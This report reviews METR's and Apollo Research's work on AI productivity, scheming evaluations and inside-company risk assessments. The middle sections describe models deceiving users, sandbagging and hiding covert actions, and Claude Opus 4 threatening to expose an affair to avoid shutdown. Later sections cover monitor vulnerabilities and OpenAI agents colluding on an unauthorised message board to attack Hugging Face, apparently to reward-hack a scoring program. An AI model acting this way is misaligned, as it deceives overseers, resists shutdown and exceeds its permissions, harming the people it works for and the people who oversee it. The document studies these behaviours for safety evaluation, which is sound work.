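| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the data alone cannot show that the tools helped. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, because many of them no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those METR surveyed said they had kept certain tasks out of the trial. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours on his own.

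Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25 hours out of 100. If she submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low. It is probably right about the direction of the bias, though the size is unknown. The argument relies on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up. The first trial gave good reason to distrust their judgement, but developers can misjudge the average time saved and still know roughly where AI helps most.

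The second trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. One developer completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much the effect of AI had grown.

Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, responded to posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from the ten returning developers and omits the 47 new ones and the interval. METR's own *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". This is stronger than the intervals justify, although the report adds that the method has become unreliable.

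### Redesigning the experiment

METR considered several replacements, and each has a drawback. It could randomly assign developers either to use AI for everything or never to use it. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer would agree to join. METR could also run shorter experiments at higher pay, or survey people instead.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have done, such as building an interactive dashboard that adds little to the project. METR doubts even the lower figures. Seven respondents gave answers of tenfold or more to at least two of the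 questions about value. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

The latest design uses a fixed task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Participants cannot withhold a fixed task, and they are more willing to work with an older model than with none. But the pilot does not show how much faster people work with either model than without AI. Like the 2023 web server experiment, it is also limited by its use of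 a single task that the researchers chose.

### Would a project accept the code?

METR ran an AI agent on a few of the tasks from its first trial. The agent's code often passed the tests but "very rarely passed manual review", according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Such a tool could score well on a benchmark and still slow an expert down.

METR (2026) tested this on a larger scale with SWE-bench Verified, a set of open-source programming tasks. It paid four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 code changes that five AI models had written for Epoch AI's benchmark runs. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

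That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had accepted years ago, and they approved only 68% of those. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem.

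The test was harder for the AI models than real work would be, because they had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The study also included no model newer than 2025. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

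### More code, few more releases

Large studies from 2026 avoid the problem of recruiting volunteers by using records of work people had done anyway. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had agents that work alongside them, and by a total of 180% once they also had agents that work on their own.

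Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan, the developers started 50% more projects and released 30% more software. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total use. They attribute this gap to the steps that still need people, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that if AI work became 10% cheaper relative to human work, the ratio of AI to human work would rise by only about 2.5%.

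These results fit METR's fairly well and support its decision not to count lines of code. Quartz (2026) reports that the latest tools led to 741% more lines but only 20% more releases. People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, and the study, unlike a randomised trial, cannot fully correct for that. It also isn't entirely independent of the industry, because it uses internal records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, and Mert Demirer also worked on the 2023 Copilot trial.

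*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that told its developers to double their output. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company kept up with the extra code mostly by having people check less of it. AI-written changes were as likely to be accepted as others, but this is weak reassurance because the checks had become more lenient. The number of changes that each developer later had to undo rose 1.4-fold, while the number of all changes rose 1.8-fold, so the mistakes people noticed had not yet risen as fast as output.

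## How does Apollo Research test whether a model would deceive its developer?

METR's benchmarks mostly depend on an AI model doing its best at each task. Apollo Research studies the possibility that the model is instead scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. A model that openly refuses an instruction or gets a sum wrong isn't scheming. The secrecy matters most because a developer can usually correct a fault it can see.

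Asking a model whether it would deceive its developer reveals almost nothing, because an honest model and a competent schemer would both answer no. Many models might also answer no simply because their training rewarded reassuring answers, whatever they would do with a set of tools. Apollo's founders recognised in 2023 that watching a model work under supervision has the same weakness.

### A task, a conflict and a record

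Apollo builds situations in which deceiving people would help a model reach a goal, and records what the model does. The tester gives an AI agent an ordinary job, along with the files and tools it needs. While working, the agent finds information showing that its instructions conflict with what its developer or employer wants. For instance, the agent might have instructions to put one objective first, while a memo among the files shows that the company now wants something else. The agent can do what the company wants, point out the conflict, or secretly pursue the original objective. Everything happens in a simulation, so a bad choice harms nobody.

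The tester records the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Afterwards the tester may ask the agent what it did. Asking helps to separate deception from incompetence, since a model that broke a rule by accident has no particular reason to deny it.

According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, researchers from Apollo and OpenAI think scheming arises when a model strongly pursues a goal, the goal differs from what its developers intended, and the model understands its own situation. A staged test can create all three conditions, with the instructions providing the goal, the memo the conflict, and the files the information about the model's situation. Testers can then find scheming much faster than they would in ordinary use. But such a test only shows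 what a model does under these conditions, not how often they occur together without staging.

### The insider-trading demonstration

Apollo's best-known early test, which concerned an employer rather than a developer, investigated whether OpenAI's GPT-4 would take illegal actions under different degrees of pressure and then lie about them. Apollo's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* summarises the results, which leaders from governments, civil society and AI companies saw at the summit on 1 November 2023.

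Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4 played Alpha, an investment bot at an invented firm called WhiteStone Inc. It received made-up inside information, of a kind traders can't legally use, and bought shares without telling the firm. When asked, it denied using insider information, according to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*. Apollo found that the model did this consistently and "even doubles down" when asked directly about the trade.

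The demonstration was striking because nobody had told the model to lie. But it involved only one model in one scenario, and nothing suggested that the model had a hidden aim of its own. It made the trade because the risk seemed worth taking for the company, then covered it up. A model would need this kind of strategic deception to scheme against its developer, but the behavior here did not amount to scheming.

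Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told the BBC that finding scenes that produced this behaviour took a targeted search, which he considered somewhat reassuring, according to a paraphrase in The Wealth Advisor. The behaviour was consistent within the scene, but such scenes were hard to find, so someone who knew only about the consistency would badly overestimate how often GPT-4 lied to its users.

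### From ingredients to in-context scheming

In 2024 Apollo tested whether models had the abilities that scheming requires. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on that model, describes 14 tasks testing how well GPT-4o could reason about itself and about other people's beliefs. Some were simple questions about what a character in a short text believes. In others, the model acted as an agent. In five of these, it had to notice that it could not complete a task without modifying itself or a future copy of itself. In four more, it could succeed only by exploiting, maintaining or creating a false belief in somebody else.

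GPT-4o answered the questions about beliefs well but did poorly when it had to apply the same kind of reasoning while acting as an agent. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. According to the card, Apollo used basic agents and made only a modest effort to get the best performance out of the model, so the results may understate what it could do.

A larger problem is that these precursor tests had "limited predictive power", which Apollo found when it compared them with its later tests of scheming itself. It published this negative result as a research note, listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. The finding makes sense, since a person who can explain how a confidence trick works may still be bad at carrying one out, and vice versa. It also means that a reassuring result on the precursor tests was weaker evidence than it seemed in 2024.

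Apollo's December 2024 paper *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming* tested this behaviour directly. "In-context" means that the model learns its goal, and that the goal conflicts with its developers' wishes, from the text it is given during the test and not from its training. Several of the six frontier models Apollo evaluated were capable of in-context scheming when Apollo "strongly nudged" them to pursue a goal. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI's o1 appeared the same day in that model's system card. o1 had used scheming as a strategy in the tests, which included scenarios about working against oversight, altering data and denying it afterwards.

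Apollo had seen milder signs that September in o1-preview, an earlier version that sometimes manipulated task data to make a misaligned action look more aligned.

The December study showed that models were, as its title says, capable of scheming, which many people had doubted. But because it nudged them strongly, it is a poor guide to how often they would scheme without a nudge. Apollo later explained in *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) that it had staged the scenarios so heavily because models of that period had little situational awareness. They rarely worked out for themselves who was overseeing them and why, so Apollo had to make this information extremely prominent in the text.

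Apollo Research later conceded that its tests make it hard to separate capability (what a model can do) from propensity (what it tends to do), and that it had known this when it published the original paper. Its 2025 work on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 shows why the distinction matters. An early version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and Apollo recommended that Anthropic not deploy it. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo then compared the early version with the released version.

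The released model schemed half as often as the earlier version when given no nudge or stated goal, but the rates did not differ significantly when the models were strongly nudged towards a goal. Anthropic's further training plausibly made the model less inclined to scheme but left its ability intact. The released version still schemed more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models, and Apollo remained unsure whether its recommendation had been adequate or overly cautious. Testing ability and inclination separately would have made that easier to judge.

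### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published a study of whether training could remove the behaviour. They used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which they did not consider capable of full scheming. They therefore counted "covert actions", a broader category that includes lying, withholding information, deliberately breaking rules and sandbagging (doing worse on a test on purpose).

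The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about a written set of rules before it acts. The rules forbade covert actions and required the model to be open without being asked. The models learned first from examples and then through reinforcement learning. The training data also included examples meant to keep them from refusing ordinary requests out of excessive caution.

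The researchers then tested both models in 26 set-ups with more than 180 environments, many of them quite unlike the training examples. The Decoder gives the rates of covert action before and after:

| Model | Before training | After training | Covert actions per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 130, then 4 |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 87, then 3 |

Both rates fell about thirtyfold. They come from staged tests, so the starting figure of 13% does not mean o3 deceived one in eight of its users. But the tests covered far more situations than the insider-trading scenario, and using the same tests before and after training makes the fall hard to dismiss.

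In some of the remaining failures, the model cited the rules against scheming correctly and broke them anyway, while in others it misquoted them to justify what it was doing. So when a model cites a rule in its reasoning, that is poor evidence that it will follow the rule.

Two further experiments suggested that the improvement might not last. In one, the researchers gave a model the hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5" and then applied safety training. The training suppressed the goal, but prompts designed to provoke the model could bring it back. In the other, they took a safety-trained model and trained it further for performance alone. Covert actions increased again, and the model referred to its rules less often. The second result is more worrying for ordinary practice because companies have strong reasons to keep improving a model's performance, and they would have to repeat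 or protect the safety training each time.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Before its joint study with OpenAI, Apollo published a note on how often Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised alignment tests. In the joint study, the models frequently speculated in their chains of thought that they were being tested, and the training against scheming made them do so more explicitly.

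The researchers checked whether suspecting a test affected the model's behaviour by editing its chain of thought. Covert actions increased when they removed the model's remarks about being tested, and decreased when they added such remarks. At least part of the improvement might therefore have come from models suspecting a test, which would not help in real use.

Suppose, for example, that a model acts covertly in 10% of cases when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of the tests, researchers will measure a rate of 8%. If a later version recognises 96% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.4%, although the model's behaviour in real use hasn't changed. A model that really did act covertly in only 0.4% of cases would get the same score. The training may well have improved o3's behaviour in real use, but researchers can't tell from the low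 score alone.

If a model deceives its testers even though it suspects a test, they still learn that it can deceive and sometimes does. Honest behavior is much weaker evidence, since a scheming model that knew about the test would behave honestly too. Apollo's tests are therefore better at showing that a model will deceive than that it won't, and companies need evidence that it won't when they decide whether to release it.

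Researchers can also count a model's suspicions only when it writes them down. In the joint study, chains of thought sometimes contained opaque terms that models used consistently but people struggled to interpret. In July 2025, Apollo and others called chain-of-thought monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

The assessments that Apollo has contributed to companies' system cards show the problem growing. Apollo Research lists its findings by model, and these are some of them:

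| Date | Model | Apollo's finding |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Capable of basic in-context scheming |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Deceptive in some scenarios, and regularly reasoned about the purpose of the tests |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Evidence of sandbagging and of strong evaluation awareness |
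| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Declined to give a formal assessment |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Low rates of covert deception, sandbagging and sabotage |
| May 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | Highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No evidence of substantially higher risk than the models it was compared with |

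Apollo's list gives no reason for declining to assess Claude Opus 4.6.

Apollo's grounds for reassurance seem to have changed over these two years. Its early verdicts, and some as late as December 2025, were that a model probably could not cause a catastrophe by scheming. Its verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol only compares that model with others. Inability to cause a catastrophe is a stronger reason for confidence than a comparison, though sandbagging weakens it, because a model may hide what it can do. Inability is also becoming harder to argue. In February 2026 Apollo reported that GPT-5.3-Codex got near-perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research and did better than the people Apollo compared it with.

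If a model is capable of harm, the case for its safety has to rest on how it tends to behave, and evaluation awareness can disguise this. Comparing it with earlier models doesn't solve the problem, because those models may also have recognised the tests.

Evaluation awareness could also undermine training. If a model behaves honestly only because it has guessed what the grader wants, rewarding it may reinforce the guessing instead of the honesty. Apollo's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026) asked whether visible misbehaviour was becoming rarer because models were better aligned or because they were better at doing whatever they believed their grader rewarded. It found that the reinforcement learning that companies use in production increases reward-seeking. This favours the second explanation but doesn't settle how much of the decline reward-seeking accounts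 for.

To keep its evaluations informative for longer, Apollo is trying to make them more realistic, partly by drawing on records of how people really use AI agents. It is also experimenting with giving models false beliefs about their situation and with intervening directly in their internal workings. It does not expect any of these methods to work indefinitely. By September 2026 Apollo was describing its tools for detecting misaligned AI as "degrading", and Hobbhahn took the same message to American lawmakers (*On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, 2026). A year earlier, he had argued in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin that researchers had a shrinking period in which models were capable enough to study but could not yet hide their scheming completely.

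Apollo has also concluded that final-checkpoint evaluations, tests of the finished model just before its release, will not be enough to assess the risk. It wants outsiders to examine the model's training, including earlier versions of the model, the tasks it trained on, the rewards it received and how the developer reacted to warning signs. A model may be less able to disguise the incentives that shaped it than its behaviour in a test. However, such a review needs far more from the company than a copy of the model. Apollo's pilot inside OpenAI, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is a first attempt at this kind of review.

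### Did the researchers prompt what they found?

Evaluation awareness is a reason to distrust good results, but an older objection applies to bad ones. If researchers write a scenario in which deception is the obvious move and keep revising it until a model deceives someone, the result may reflect how they designed the scenario more than how the model tends to behave.

The UK's AI Security Institute made a version of this argument in July 2025. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had presented Apollo's insider-trading demonstration at the summit. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute's researchers complained that many studies of scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and overstated their results. They compared the field to 1970s research on whether apes could learn sign language, in which scientists eager to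 talk to chimpanzees read too much into scattered observations.

Experiments need control conditions because a model that deceives may only be following instructions. Suppose an agent deceives its overseers in 30 of 100 runs when told to reach a goal whatever happens, and in two of 100 when the experimenter removes that instruction. Most of the 30 cases would then reflect obedience to a reckless instruction rather than a secret aim. That is still a fault, and it matters because real users write reckless instructions. Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford, argues that scheming requires intent, so a model has to act of its own accord. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, thinks researchers should ask how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely and what mechanism produces it.

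The clearest example of a staged scene came from a 2025 study by Anthropic, not Apollo. The researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that whenever a model found a harmless way out, the team removed it, until the harmful choice was the best one left. He denied that this amounted to telling the model what to do, because it could always have accepted being replaced.

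Lynch and other defenders of these tests say they are looking for the worst a model will do, much as engineers load a bridge beyond its normal traffic. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of the Anthropic study, also pointed out that the institute's complaints did not apply to every paper. The institute acknowledged this and praised the control condition in one 2024 study led by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The institute's researchers also said they wanted more rigorous methods because they took the risk seriously.

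Apollo accepts that its original tests mixed ability with inclination, and that experiments so far show models can scheme in specific settings but not whether the behaviour will persist in future systems. It says it used heavy staging because earlier models were limited, and that recent ones routinely think about the purpose of a task without such prompting. In the comparison of the two Claude Opus 4 versions, the released model still schemed to some extent without any nudge. The objection is therefore strong against citing the 2023 and 2024 studies as evidence of how often models deceive people, but much weaker against the narrower claim that they could.

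A model that recognises a staged scene might also treat it as fiction and play the villain, which would make bad results as doubtful as good ones. The joint study with OpenAI offers some evidence against this, because models acted covertly less often when reminded that they might be in a test. If they had been playing a role, one would expect them to do so more often. But the finding covers two OpenAI models and is an average, so it doesn't rule out role-playing in particular scenes.

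Secrecy may also make it hard for Apollo Research to be more rigorous. Other scientists need the details of an experiment to repeat it, but Apollo gives new projects its highest level of confidentiality by default and redacts sensitive information from what it publishes. One practical reason for caution, besides the danger of misuse, is that published test scenarios can end up in future models' training data and make the tests easier for those models to recognise.

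Apollo warned in January 2024 that the reliability of evaluations would matter most when a company lost a great deal of money from a decision not to deploy a model and challenged that decision in court. Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 would have been hard to defend in such a case, because Apollo later questioned whether the advice had been too cautious.

Evidence from outside the laboratory would help to answer the objection that the tests are contrived. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects reports of AI systems apparently scheming in real use. It agrees that laboratory set-ups are "sometimes contrived", according to SoylentNews' *Centre for Long-Term Resilience finds a 5x increase in scheming-related AI incidents*. Over five months, the number of credible incidents it found rose 4.9-fold, while online discussion of scheming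 rose 1.7-fold. None of the incidents was catastrophic, but they included cases of models ignoring direct instructions and lying to users.

These reports are good evidence that such behaviour also occurs outside staged tests. They can't be used to calculate how often it happens, because people were also using more AI agents during those months, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without incident. Apollo's monitoring tools could eventually count those tasks for the customers who use them.

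## What have outsiders learned from inside the companies?

Anyone can test a released model by paying for it, but some of the most important questions about AI risk concern things customers never see. A company may use a model internally for months without selling it, and only the company knows how closely its staff watch their AI agents or why its models are improving. Since 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have let METR look into some of this, under varying agreements.

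### A checklist for GPT-5

OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 about four weeks before its release in August 2025, including the model's chains of thought. METR measured the model's time horizon but couldn't tell from its tests alone whether the result was too low. For example, OpenAI might have trained the model in a way that made its written reasoning misleading, or might know of abilities that the tests had missed. METR therefore sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about such possibilities. It relied partly on the answers when it concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, copying itself onto other machines or sabotaging its developers' work.

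If true, OpenAI's answers about its own product ruled out explanations that no amount of extra testing could have ruled out, but METR had no way to verify them. They were still better evidence than no answers, because a company that gives an evaluator false answers takes some risk that employees who know better might speak up.

### Reviews of Anthropic's arguments

Anthropic instead wrote its own cases that its models were safe enough and asked METR to criticise them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the first of these, about the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called this risk very low but not negligible. It gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out.

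METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but disputed parts of Anthropic's argument. It also admitted that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had mostly represented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

METR was much more critical in May, when it examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its employees. METR thought the survey showed little, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and METR's own research had found that people answer such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

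METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a whole field. Anthropic was probably right, but its report did not establish this. A reader of the public report could have criticised the survey's design, but the miscounted answer would have been much harder to notice.

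METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, since AI might speed up AI research enough to be dangerous even while people still did part of the work. METR later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure this speedup.

### Four companies at once

A review of one company's argument covers only the risks the company chose to write about. METR chose the question itself for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chains of thought. Each also told METR how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving.

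METR wanted to know whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). METR can learn a lot about means from a released model, but opportunity depends on how a company monitors its agents, which outsiders can't see.

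METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against attempts to find and shut them down. It expected the agents to become substantially better at this within months.

METR said only "plausibly" and did not claim that any such deployment had happened. It was not more alarmed because it judged that a rogue group of agents would not have been robust in early 2026, meaning that people could still have stopped it. METR doubted that this would remain so easy.

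METR acknowledged that any company could leave the exercise without public notice before approving the release of its non-public information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers don't know whether a fifth left. A company that expected an embarrassing result could have left, so the published findings may come from the companies with the least to hide. This bias is probably small here because the four include most of the leading American developers, but it would matter more if companies began to leave.

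The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor important to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Readers can therefore learn roughly how dangerous the industry's internal agents were, but not which company had the worst safeguards.

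### The attack on Hugging Face

During a test of their cybersecurity skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

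Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but only OpenAI's records showed how the agents had cooperated and what they had written about their reasons. METR thought the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. This looks more like an extreme form of reward hacking than scheming for a long-term goal, though the effect on Hugging Face was the same. That interpretation relies on the agents' own account of their reasons, and chains of thought are not always reliable.

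The attack came two months after METR wrote that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments. The agents did things together that no person had permitted, although the case differed slightly from the one METR described because OpenAI had started the agents itself.

METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents up to 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its live systems, but METR had not verified this.

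### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its most detailed look inside a company, METR studied a possible feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which could make extreme and dangerous abilities appear suddenly. Many people at METR did not expect to find much acceleration yet. AI research tends to bring diminishing returns, and much of its progress has come from using more computing power, so a large acceleration would probably require some other input to grow very fast.

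From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's records and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic gave them data on training compute, the efficiency of its methods, headcount, code production and spending on AI agents. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently, and collected and analysed data for the study. Anthropic withheld a few things as too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics from the start.

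The most valuable data concerned models that the public had never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones by using the date when most employees got access in place of a release date.

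METR worked from benchmark scores, some sample tasks and marked answers that Anthropic supplied. It did not run the models itself or ask to (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR was therefore independent in its analysis but not in its measurements.

### Twice as fast as before?

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025, and the answer depended considerably on how it did this:

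| Estimate | Speed of improvement compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure, in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

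METR's main figure is higher than Anthropic's because it includes the newest unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. The internal models make that harder to argue because they continue the steeper trend, which outsiders could not have known in October.

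The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include or its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Changing the assumptions about difficulty gives a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. The best models are also outgrowing Anthropic's benchmarks, just as they outgrew METR's older time horizon tasks.

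METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate the progress it was making at the time, which would make its recent progress look faster than it really is. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress. The first explanation favours 1.4 and the second favours 1.9, and the scores alone aren't enough to decide between them.

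METR based its overall judgement on more than benchmarks, including evidence that Anthropic redacted, so its staff believe the figure of "about twice" is better supported than the table shows. Most of those who worked on the study accepted the estimate, but METR acknowledged considerable uncertainty and disagreement within the team.

The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can check. METR does not know how well the estimate applies to messier work. Its time horizon study, published two weeks later, gives some reason for doubt, since models did much worse on open-ended tasks. Speeding up checkable work could still make AI research much faster, because a lot of research consists of writing code and running experiments.

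### How much of it is AI?

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. If the overall rate is 1.3 times the old rate, the rate without AI would be about 1.06 times, and if the overall rate is 3 times, it would be 1.4 times.

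METR is more confident about what did not cause the acceleration. It saw how much compute Anthropic used for training and ruled out that this had begun to grow faster. This is probably the study's most useful negative result. Epoch has no reliable compute figures for many recent models, so outsiders would otherwise have found it hard to tell whether the acceleration came from better research or from faster growth in compute.

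METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the speedup in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for it. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Both explanations could be true, which makes it difficult to assign a percentage to AI. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure either.

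Anthropic's employees gave much larger figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because the programmers in its 2025 trial had misjudged how AI affected their speed. Even if the answers were accurate, a researcher who prepares experiments 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the computers to run them.

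Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had tried in July to estimate the effect from public information. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed. The assumption about quality is doubtful, since elsewhere AI has increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. His calculation also concerns the output of individual researchers, while the November study estimated the progress of the company's models.

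According to METR, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, and so far it mainly assists people. But researchers at Anthropic described early signs that AI could soon contribute more independently, and METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months. METR is not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. It could also have missed a bottleneck that Anthropic's staff had not noticed or had not been free to discuss.

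### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could state its overall conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It also listed in a table, in general terms, what it had seen but could not describe in detail, including estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

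Readers can check some of the study but not the most important parts. They can compare the scores of released Claude models with Epoch's index and see whether METR's conclusions follow from the trend it published. They can't test the scores of the unreleased models or see why METR found no bottlenecks. They also can't examine the evidence on algorithms, which would help show whether AI caused the acceleration. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

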